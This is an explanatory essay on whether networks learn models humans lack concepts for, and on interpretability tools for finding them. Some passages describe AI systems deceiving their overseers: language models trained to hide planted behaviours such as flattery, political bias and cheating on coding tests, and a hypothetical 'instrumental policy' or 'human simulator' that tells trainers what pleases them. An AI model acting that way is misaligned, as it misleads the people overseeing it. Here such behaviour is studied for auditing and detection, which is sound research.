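In 2022, a year after AlphaFold's publication, Roney and Ovchinnikov suggested another explanation in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. AlphaFold, they proposed, had learned to estimate how well a shape suits a sequence, much as an energy function would, and needed the related sequences mainly to find a good starting shape. To test this, they gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence without any related sequences, and supplied a candidate shape through an input meant for the known structures of similar proteins. They then measured AlphaFold's confidence in its answer and how closely the answer resembled the candidate.

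They did this for 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate shapes. The ranking from AlphaFold's output had an average correlation of 0.925 with the true ranking. DeepAccNet, a network built for this purpose, reached 0.831, and the hand-designed energy function of the program Rosetta reached 0.760. Without a candidate shape or related sequences, AlphaFold predicted the shapes of the same proteins badly, so it could recognise good shapes that it could not find on its own.

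AlphaFold may have seen some of these proteins in training, so the researchers also tested it on proteins from CASP14, a 2020 competition, where it again beat every other method of ranking candidates. They also searched for shapes that AlphaFold rated highly, which clearly improved its predictions for 50 of 123 proteins that it had to predict from a single sequence. They then searched for sequences that suited a given shape and recovered 29 per cent of the amino acids in the natural sequences, about as many as design methods based on energy functions do. One learned function helped with several problems, which is much better evidence of a general model than a good forecast would be.

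But Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any function that has its best value near a protein's natural shape and roughly tracks how likely a shape is, and they do not claim that AlphaFold calculates a physical energy. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) tested AlphaFold's predictions of whether proteins attach to LC8, another protein. AlphaFold's scores correlated with the measured strength of attachment, but the paper concludes that the learned function probably resembles the natural one only near its minima, the shapes that proteins settle into. A Keplerian model has a similar limitation, since it is accurate on the paths that planets follow but has no rule for forces anywhere else.

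Unlike in the retina case, nobody had asked AlphaFold's designers to explain a result that seemed impossible. Roney and Ovchinnikov found the function because biologists had long thought of folding in terms of energy, and AlphaFold happened to have an input that let them test the idea without reading its weights.

### From a trained network to a new finding

The retinal work also shows that inspecting a network is far from enough to make a scientific discovery. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) applied the approach to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. A network could predict the sex of these patients too, even with little training data. The researchers suggest that the disease may look different in men and women. This is a hypothesis for doctors to test. It has not had a second check like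 the one Delavari and colleagues ran, which eliminated four of the nine differences that had passed their first check.

Yamashita and colleagues give a similar example, using measurements rather than a network's activations. They combined their 42 measurements into a score from 0, for the most typically male retina, to 1, for the most typically female. When they analysed sex, age, smoking and both diseases together, only sex was clearly related to the score. Women with diabetes averaged 0.74 and women without it 0.64, so the score might also be a marker of disease, but the study included only 27 women with diabetes.

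Researchers who inspect a network may also find only what they already knew. In the experiment on atomic nuclei, Kitouni and colleagues trained a second network on artificial data calculated from an established nuclear theory, and it formed the same helix as the network trained on real measurements. The helix is good evidence that the network recovered known physics, but not that it found anything new. Internò and colleagues likewise recognised the formula for the gas's energy because they already knew it. A new formula from the same procedure would have needed a test on other data to distinguish it from the nonsense that the procedure produced for supernovae.

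### Models that cause no surprise

Experts noticed the retinal result because they had thought the task was impossible. A network can also use unnoticed structure to do a task people expect it to do, and then nobody has a reason to investigate.

Poplin and colleagues' study contains a possible example. They trained a network to predict from retinal photographs who would have a heart attack or similar event within five years, and it reached an AUC of 0.70. A standard risk calculator, which uses facts such as age and blood pressure, reached 0.72. The network may have made much of its prediction by estimating the patient's age. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66, and the researchers' other networks could estimate age from the same photographs. A doctor might instead assume that the network was detecting damaged blood vessels, since vessels are visible in the retina. The network's AUC doesn't show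 whether it was estimating age, and we can see the possibility only because the researchers had also tried to predict age.

Flint's network would attract just as little attention, because its owners want accurate forecasts and get them. The astronomers could expose its model by testing the network on a task that seems unrelated. For example, they could train a simple readout from its activations to predict the path of a comet or the height of the tides. If this worked much better with the planet network than with an untrained one, they would have a surprising result to explain, even if they had no concept of gravity.

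Another way to look for unnoticed structure is to compare the network with the best model people can build from the quantities they know. In predicting sex from retinal photographs, the network is still ahead by perhaps ten percentage points, which suggests that the known measurements miss something. But this test works only if the hidden model improves the predictions. A network that used Newton's law to predict the motion of a lone planet would do no better than an astronomer using Kepler's ellipses, so the comparison would not reveal that the network had used the law.

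A network's errors can also help reveal what structure it uses. Errors on diseased eyes led Korot and colleagues to the fovea, much as errors in the predictions for Uranus led astronomers to Neptune. Researchers get no such clues if they test a network only under familiar conditions.

### Why the known cases give no rate

Known cases cannot show how often networks contain models that nobody has noticed, because a model is no longer unnoticed once someone finds it. If N networks contain such a model and people discover each one with probability p, they will know of about N·p cases. People would know of about five cases if there were five in total and they found them all, but also if there were 500 and they found one in a hundred.

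The known cases are also not a random sample. Hospitals record sex and, often, race, so researchers could train networks to predict them and check the answers. They could not have done the same for a trait that is visible in the retina but that no hospital records. AlphaFold was famous and open to outside tests, and Chen and colleagues built their system to have very few variables. Researchers are much less likely to find a model in an obscure network if it is spread over thousands of activations and unrelated to anything anyone has measured. A list of successes also leaves out the searches that found nothing, which researchers often do not publish.

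Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, and in principle it could also estimate how many structures in a network have gone unnoticed. Suppose two teams search the same network independently. One finds 20 structures and the other 30, and 15 of these are the same. The estimated total is 20 × 30 / 15, or 40, so the teams would have missed about five between them. The estimate assumes that a structure one team misses is no harder than the rest for the other team to find. If both teams lack the same concept, they will miss the same structures, and the estimate will leave out those structures, which matter most for Flint's question.

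## How can interpreters find a model for which they have no concept?

A researcher needs to know the correct forces to fit a linear probe for force, so someone with no concept of force can't use this method. Flint's astronomers would need methods that start from the activations alone. Several such methods exist, but a person still has to interpret their output, such as a list of features or a number of dimensions.

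### Sparse autoencoders

A layer with a thousand activations can keep track of more than a thousand properties if only a few of them apply at a time. Each property then has its own direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across the layer, and the activations are the sum of the patterns that currently apply. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these patterns. It is a small network that turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's pattern by its strength and adding up the results. In the standard version described by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises the average of

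|x − x̂|² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths is a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much it counts. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

This objective doesn't refer to planets or forces, so the method needs no target. It also leaves out the network's forecasts, which means a feature can help rebuild the activations without contributing to the forecasts.

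The features also come without names, so researchers usually show a language model the inputs on which a feature is most active and have it write a description. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) scores each description by how well a language model can use it to tell which marks in a set of passages correctly show where the feature is active.

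This procedure favours concepts that people already have, because one program describes the feature in words and another applies that description. A feature that no familiar word fits will get a vague description and a low score, just as random noise would, so researchers may discard it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) kept only the places in a text where a language model judged that the active features had a common theme, and treated the rest as probable noise. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald likewise used enstrophy, a quantity physicists already knew, to choose which features of their fluid model to examine.

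### How far to trust the features

Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from known patterns. They mixed 3,200 patterns into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 patterns in each list and some far more common than others. The autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true patterns, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The patterns they found were nearly all common ones, so a feature that matters only when a comet passes close to Jupiter would be easy to miss.

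On a real language model, trained autoencoders left about 15 per cent of the variation unexplained. When the researchers held parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values, 21 per cent was left unexplained, and the features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. This is slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because in one of the restricted versions training could still turn each pattern by up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which leaves room for some learning.

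Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained models, so a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network learned. The features from random networks tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, whereas those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

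The features also change from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 131,000 features each on the same activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The two shared only 30 per cent of their features. When they trained nine autoencoders on a smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear, high-scoring descriptions, so an astronomer who ran the tool once could miss an intelligible feature by chance.

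Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and a feature from one run reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others on average. Their autoencoders were an eighth the size of those for Llama, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller autoencoders agree more. Removing the unstable features barely affected the language model's predictions. Those features also occupied much the same region of the activations in every run, though their individual directions differed. One would expect this of a quantity like force, because a plane has no natural axes and two runs could describe the same force with different features.

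### Counting dimensions

Interpreters can also measure how many independent quantities the activations depend on, without examining individual features, as Chen and colleagues did for films of moving objects. Astronomers who use circles specified by 13 numbers to describe each planet could learn from such a measurement that a shorter description exists. Seven numbers are enough to describe a planet if the network has trained on many solar systems and follows one planet at a time.

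Interpreters could not tell from the number what the shorter description is, because Kepler's and Newton's models both need seven. A transformer's activations may also encode other things, such as its position in the record, and these would raise the estimate.

The astronomers could also learn from the shape that the activations trace. As a planet repeats its orbit, the part of the activations that represents its state should trace a closed loop. For two planets whose periods have no simple ratio, the path should gradually cover a doughnut-shaped surface. The astronomers could also search for weighted sums of activations that hardly change as a planet orbits but differ between planets. These would probably include the size of the ellipse, and perhaps energy and angular momentum, which the astronomers have no names for. Identifying a quantity is harder than finding it, though, as with the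 variables that Chen and colleagues found but could not identify.

### Blind tests of investigators

Researchers have begun to measure how well these tools work for people who don't know what they are looking for. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, four teams examined a language model with a hidden objective, and three found it. People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which proposes and tests explanations by itself.

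They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of a Llama model and trained the models not to admit to it. One model flattered its users, for example, and another favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

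With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool used an auxiliary program to write many varied openings and collect the model's continuations. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the network. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

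Autoencoders did sometimes help. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder produced features about the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that coming up with the right hypothesis is hard, though checking one against the evidence is easy. They also expect more capable investigators to make better use of the tools.

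Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, ran a more tightly controlled test. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input listed ten named facts, about a car for instance, and the rule depended on one to four of them. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table shows its accuracy for models that had not been trained to explain themselves:

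| Information besides the ten decisions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7% |

Gradient methods estimate how much a slight change to each part of the input would change the output. They helped because they track what the network does with a fact, whereas the autoencoder features did not show which facts mattered to the decision. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent look for better methods. After 78 experiments over 25.5 hours, it had gained another one or two percentage points and found no new kind of evidence.

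*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that researchers create such behaviours by training on narrow data, so the results may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A bigger problem for Flint's question is that the investigators already had all the concepts they needed, even though they didn't know which one to look for. Every planted behaviour can be described in a sentence of ordinary English, and every rule in the other test uses facts that the input names. The astronomers would have to do the same search and also invent the concept.

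### New concepts from a chess program

The best evidence that people can learn a concept they lacked comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the network that are absent from human play. They proceeded as follows:

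1. Collect positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. This favours ideas that the program learned late.
2. Compare AlphaZero's chosen line of play with inferior ones. Find a weighted sum of activations, using as few of them as possible, that is at least as high at every step of the chosen line as in the alternatives. This sum is a candidate concept.
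3. Find other positions in which the same weighted sum favours the chosen line, and use them to train an earlier version of the network that usually picks different moves there. Keep the concept if the earlier version then plays new positions of the same kind better. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. Check whether patterns of activations from AlphaZero's own games can reproduce the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games can. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those left.

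The last step is to count dimensions. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and positions from human games spanned 7,857, although the raw inputs from AlphaZero's games spanned slightly fewer than those from human games. The count weights every direction equally, however little the activations vary along it, so it is only a hint that AlphaZero's games contain something new.

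Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

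Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because changes this uneven imply at least 0.3. Even at 0.3, the average gain would be more than two and a half times the standard error.

It is less certain that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may only have encouraged the grandmasters to look for odd moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of the network, concept puzzles worked much better than random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they did not make this comparison with the grandmasters.

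In one puzzle, the grandmaster would have moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king. It then brings the bishop back to that central square. The weakness later makes it worth giving up the queen. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what this puzzle had in common with others for the same concept. People may therefore have learned to use a concept from examples before anyone could define it.

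### What an astronomer might see

The astronomers could adapt the comparison with human games. They would give the network real records of the planets and artificial records calculated from their best model. Any direction that the network uses only for the real records would point to something their model lacks. With centuries of data, this might reveal the gravitational pull between Jupiter and Saturn. For a lone planet on a perfect ellipse, the two sets of records would be identical, so the comparison would reveal nothing.

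Suppose the network calculates the Sun's pull on each planet. The pull is an arrow that can point anywhere in the plane of the orbit. Feature strengths are never negative, so a sparse autoencoder needs at least three features to represent the pull and would probably use more, each active when the planet is on a certain side of the Sun and within a certain range of distances. In a list of features, these would look like a crude map of the planet's position. To find the pull, an astronomer would have to notice that these features' directions all lie in one plane of the network's activation space. Plotting the activations in that plane would give a single arrow that points at the Sun and shrinks to a quarter of its length when the distance doubles.

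She might still give it the wrong name. For Mars, the arrow is 45 per cent longer at the planet's closest approach to the Sun than at its farthest point. The angle that Mars sweeps out each day as seen from the Sun changes by the same proportion, because by Kepler's law of equal areas it too falls with the square of the distance along any one orbit. An astronomer who knew Kepler's laws would reasonably label the arrow's length "angular speed", and the label would fit the data for Mars perfectly.

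It would fail when she compared planets. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its angular speed is about 12 times smaller, but its arrow would be 27 times shorter. If she multiplied each arrow's length by the square of the planet's distance from the Sun, she would get the same number for every planet, and that constant would be hard to dismiss even if she had no idea what it meant.

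She would still have to work out that the arrow is a change in velocity, which she could test by adding it to the planet's last movement. She would know nothing about mass, because with a single Sun, its mass is just part of the constant. If the network also predicted the motion of Jupiter's moons, she would find a constant about a thousand times smaller for them and might wonder what Jupiter has less of than the Sun. She also couldn't learn from a network trained on the sky that the arrow is related to the way an apple falls.

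Gradient methods could give her a more direct clue. If a network that sees a long record uses the Newtonian step, moving the current position slightly should move the forecast about twice as far. Moving the previous position should move the forecast as far as that position moved, but in the opposite direction, and earlier positions should have no effect. She would recognise "twice the current position minus the previous one" as the next point on a straight line. The forecast's sensitivity to the current position would also differ slightly from two. In the units of Liu and colleagues' orbits, at a distance of 1, it would be 2.08 towards or away from the star and 1.96 sideways, and the differences from two would shrink eightfold when the distance doubled. From this she would learn that the network continues each planet in a straight line and then corrects for where the Sun is, which is most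 of Newton's idea. A Keplerian network's forecast would instead depend on positions throughout the record. But a network that uses forces might also average over many positions to reduce noise, and she could then mistake it for a Keplerian one.

### Will people be able to grasp what they find?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects networks to learn many of the concepts people use. He argues that noise drowns out most details of an object at a distance, and that a good concept summarises what is left. He calls such summaries natural abstractions. Any person or network that has to predict distant events with limited resources should find them useful. For example, a planet's position, velocity and mass matter to the motion of another planet, but the arrangement of its rocks hardly does.

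AlphaZero provides some evidence that a program can develop concepts people understand without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's activations. They also split the activations into parts without specifying any concepts in advance, and people could interpret several of the parts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as language and image models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. The match reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh's team left open whether that is a strong match.

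Networks that learn to represent the same things need not learn the same law. Position and velocity summarise a planet's motion well, but so does an ellipse with the planet's place marked on it. Liu and colleagues' transformers encoded force or ellipses more precisely depending on how much of the past they could use as input. If a network's understanding is fractured, as Freeborn suspects, there may be no single concept to find.

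Other chess research suggests that networks move away from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They call the deeper layers "alien", which is a strong word for lower accuracy, since those layers may have dropped information the network no longer needed or stored it in another form.

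*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced systems will keep roughly human concepts for things people can perceive, such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to pick them out. It predicts alien concepts in theoretical physics and mathematics, where people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts with better ones since the ancient Greeks. On this view, gravity, which is unknown in Flint's world, counts as an alien concept there, even though mass and position are about as natural as abstractions get.

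In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that attempts to explain networks by their internal mechanisms can succeed only if an unproved conjecture is true. The conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise to new cases. Known cases such as modular addition support the conjecture but cannot prove it for networks in general.

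We already know that the planets' motion has a short explanation that people can understand, but it was hard to find. Kepler had excellent data, the right curve and, in his law of equal areas, a quantity that falls with the square of the distance. He published that law in 1609, 78 years before Newton published his law of gravity.

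## Could people simply ask the network what it has learned?

Flint's network outputs only positions, so his astronomers would have to train it to describe what it has learned. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint imagines them training it to output a description of the underlying physical process along with its forecasts. Training needs a score for every description, but the astronomers can't compare the descriptions with the laws of motion because they don't know those laws. They can score the forecasts for accuracy, but the descriptions only for being short and plausible. Flint concludes that they would be training the network to write short descriptions that people find plausible, which may have little to do with the truth.

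### Answers that please the trainer

Christiano makes this argument by comparing three models. The first, M, is a good forecaster that answers only questions people can check. The second, M*, uses everything M has learned and also explains it truthfully. The third, which Christiano calls the "instrumental policy", treats every question as asking which answer would most please its trainer, so it gives true answers only when they earn the best score.

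Suppose the astronomers believe that each planet rides on a turning crystal sphere, while the network calculates a pull towards the Sun. They ask whether the Sun pulls on Mars, and nobody can check the answer. M gives no answer, and M* answers yes. The instrumental policy answers that a sphere carries Mars, because the astronomers will find that most believable. If they ask where Mars will be in ten days, M* and the instrumental policy give the same answer, because the astronomers will check where Mars is and only the right position will score well.

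Christiano expects the instrumental policy because it may be much simpler than M*. M* needs extra machinery to turn the network's internal quantities into words, whereas the instrumental policy only has to substitute one question for another. He concedes that this policy would do badly in a model that understood little about its training. A network that has seen only planets is such a model, though it would learn something about the astronomers' tastes from every score. He also notes that the instrumental policy takes more computation per answer, because it has to work out both what is true and what to say, but he did not see how to turn this difference into a method for getting honest answers.

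### Two kinds of reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, developed the worry into a research problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a network predicts what a camera will show. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the network must take this into account to predict the picture. People therefore add a "reporter", a second output that shares the network's computation, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it only on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers will stay truthful in harder ones.

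Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the network's variables into the terms of the question. A "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the same pictures would believe. The two give the same answers wherever people are right, so the training data can't favour either in those cases. Where people have mislabelled a case, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistake.

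Flint's astronomers might train a reporter on questions such as whether Mars is drifting backwards against the stars tonight. They could then ask again whether the Sun pulls on Mars. A human simulator would answer no, whatever the network does, because that is what the astronomers believe. A direct translator would answer yes if the network calculates a pull, but no if the network only fits ellipses to the planet's path. So even an honest reporter would describe only the network's model, which may leave out something true about the planets.

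The diamond problem is easier than Flint's in one way, because Christiano and colleagues chose facts that people understand, so the direct translator always has a human concept to translate into. In Flint's problem, the astronomers can ask about a pull only if they already suspect one. Even a perfect direct translator could not translate a quantity they have no concept of.

### Testing the law and testing the network

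Flint's problem is also easier than the diamond problem in one way, because people can test a law of nature by calculating with it. If a description includes a formula for the pull, an astronomer can use it to predict the motion of Jupiter's moons or a new comet without consulting the network. The astronomers could therefore score each description by how accurately its formula predicts the motion of bodies missing from the training data. A story about crystal spheres would then score badly, however plausible it sounded. Even the instrumental policy would have to supply a formula that works to score well.

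This supports Christiano's view that scientific hypotheses are less of a worry than intuitions, which nobody can apply by hand to new cases. But the test has limits even for laws, because Kepler's and Newton's models give the same forecasts for a lone planet. To choose between them, the astronomers would need other cases, such as a comet that passes close to Jupiter. If they had only lone planets to test, they would again have to judge by plausibility.

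A successful test of the law also doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose a network forecasts by fitting ellipses, but has also learned to output Newton's formula from training on descriptions. The formula would pass every test, and might be worth more to the astronomers than the network. But they would be wrong to trust the network's own forecast for that comet, because Jupiter pulls the comet off its earlier ellipse as it passes nearby.

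Tests can also reveal that some claims about the network are wrong. If the network's description states that only the last two positions matter, the astronomers can change an earlier position and see whether the forecast changes. Such tests are easy to run because they need only made-up records. But they can't distinguish between two methods that give the same forecasts for every record tried. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict planets, but finding out what happens inside the network requires intervening on its activations.

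### Asking for distances, and designing the answer in

One commenter on Flint's post suggested asking the network for answers people can check, rather than for explanations. For example, it could predict where a planet will appear from the observer's own location, or how far away it is.

These requests can be useful. In Ptolemy's scheme, Mars is always farther away than the Sun, but it actually comes within about 56 million kilometres of the Earth, while the Sun is 150 million kilometres away. Two observers 7,000 kilometres apart would see Mars at its nearest in directions that differ by up to a 140th of a degree, which is too little for the naked eye but measurable with a good telescope. A network that had to predict both views this precisely would need to account for Mars's distance. Training on such views could therefore make a quantity important that the original task let the network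 ignore, much as having to predict touch made stiffness readable in the PokeWorld networks. But distance is part of the planets' state, and a network that represented every distance could still fit ellipses. The commenter thought it a bigger problem that nobody could connect a verbal description with what happened inside the network.

Flint himself proposed relying less on machine learning's search for high-scoring programs and more on design, which is how engineers make aeroplanes and toothbrushes. He wrote that it would be odd to find a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of various shapes and another only grades them. Christiano replied that search was far outperforming design in AI, but he had some hope for design, mainly because AI systems might one day do the designing.

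Other commenters doubted that the choice was so sharp. One described AlphaZero as a mixture, because people designed its method for looking ahead and it learned the rest in training. Another pointed out that a system whose every part people understand becomes harder to understand once it has read a book. Flint agreed that a well-designed system would still search for explanations of what it observes. The solar-system graph network is also a mixture, since its designers built in Newton's second law and let it learn the force from training.

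### Reading out what a language model knows

The best evidence comes from language models, because they already answer questions. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched models' activations for a signal that behaves as truth should, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. They found it without being told which answers were correct. Answers read from the signal were about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own, and they remained accurate when the researchers prompted the models to answer wrongly.

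But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that many signals other than truth have this property, including whether a character mentioned in the text would agree with the statement. In some of their experiments, the method found the character's opinion instead of the truth, which is much like training a human simulator by accident.

Alex Mallen and colleagues tested whether honest answers carry over from easy questions to hard ones. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then fitted linear probes to recover the right answers. Their best probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to fit it. This is encouraging for direct translation, but the researchers needed to know some right answers, and the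 questions used concepts that people already had.

Models can also put into words a rule that no single training example contains. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. With no distances in the prompt, the models could then identify the unknown city as Paris, for example, and answer questions about it. In other tests, models trained on pairs of numbers could write down the function relating each pair. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated rules. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training examples contained no such descriptions.

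These cases come closest to what Flint wanted, a rule inferred from scattered observations and stated in plain words. But the models already had concepts of Paris and risk, so training only had to connect new examples to them. Flint's network would have to describe a concept that nobody had named.

### Putting activations into words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, also trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them, using about a million examples whose answers they knew. They tested these oracles on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of inspecting the activations. In another test, the model being inspected had learned facts about invented people in training, and the oracle had to read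 those facts from its activations when the prompt contained only a person's name. The oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

These results are impressive, because the answers were not in the text the models were reading. They are also far too unreliable to settle what a network has learned. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly, and they did not train the oracles to express uncertainty. More specialised training may not help, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts when trained on models with secrets.

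Flint's astronomers couldn't supply a million right answers, so a method that needs none would suit them better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. A describer turns an activation h into text, and a reconstructor uses only this text to produce an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the average of

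|h − ĥ|²

Anthropic explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so descriptions are judged by how well the activations can be reconstructed from them. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Some of the descriptions correspond to things the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the describer's text included "rabbit" before the model had written the word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. About half the time, the model then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or a similar rhyme. In another experiment, they asked the model for an odd number but revealed in the prompt that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model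 choose odd numbers more often. The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so it had evidently changed something the choice depended on.

However, a false description can still allow a good reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the describer writes "the sphere that carries Mars is turning 45 per cent faster than at its slowest". There is no sphere, but the figure implies that Mars is at its closest to the Sun, and a reconstructor could learn to turn it into exactly the right pull. The describer and reconstructor would then score perfectly with a false theory, and astronomers who believed in spheres would find the description plausible.

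Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the describers make false claims at a substantial rate, more often about details than about general themes. Claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text given to the model, which people can also read, and not claims about what the model was thinking, which are the kind Flint's astronomers would need. Longer training may not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level as training continued, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained unsupported details. That paper proposes a different training objective that slows this growth.

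The method also recovers secrets only some of the time. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of twelve models with secret words named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and described the difference, which revealed the word for most of their test models.

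Explaining activations by example avoids some of these problems. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a model trained to write texts that strongly activate a given direction in another model. People can check each text by running the other model on it. For a planet network, the examples would be records of orbits, which need no words. If a direction represented a strong gravitational pull, the examples might all show planets close to heavy stars. The astronomers could verify that these records activate the direction, but they would still have to work out what the records have in common.

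### Rewarding answers about behaviour

Another way around the instrumental policy is to ask the model questions about itself whose answers can be checked. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate role, called the observer, to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer has the same weights as the model's usual assistant, but training rewards it only for describing the assistant accurately. For one kind of question, the observer predicts how the assistant's behaviour would change if a specific part of the prompt were different. The researchers find the right answer by making the change and running the assistant several times.

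They then tested whether the observer could recognise behaviour outside its training, such as cheating on programming tasks or changing an opinion to please the user. The table gives the average AUC in these tests:

| Source of the answer | AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant given similar training, without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
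| Another model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Assistant simply asked | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same questions and answers scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests the observer benefited from sharing the assistant's weights, not only from learning what models like it tend to do.

Flint's astronomers could train a planet network in the same way, for instance by asking how its forecast would change if the planet had been slightly closer to the Sun a week ago. They could check every answer without knowing any physics. Correct answers would make a false account of the network's method less likely. But the reward depends only on behaviour, so an observer could learn to predict the forecasts perfectly and still give a wrong account of the calculation behind them, if that account implied the same forecasts.

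### When the explanation itself earns the reward

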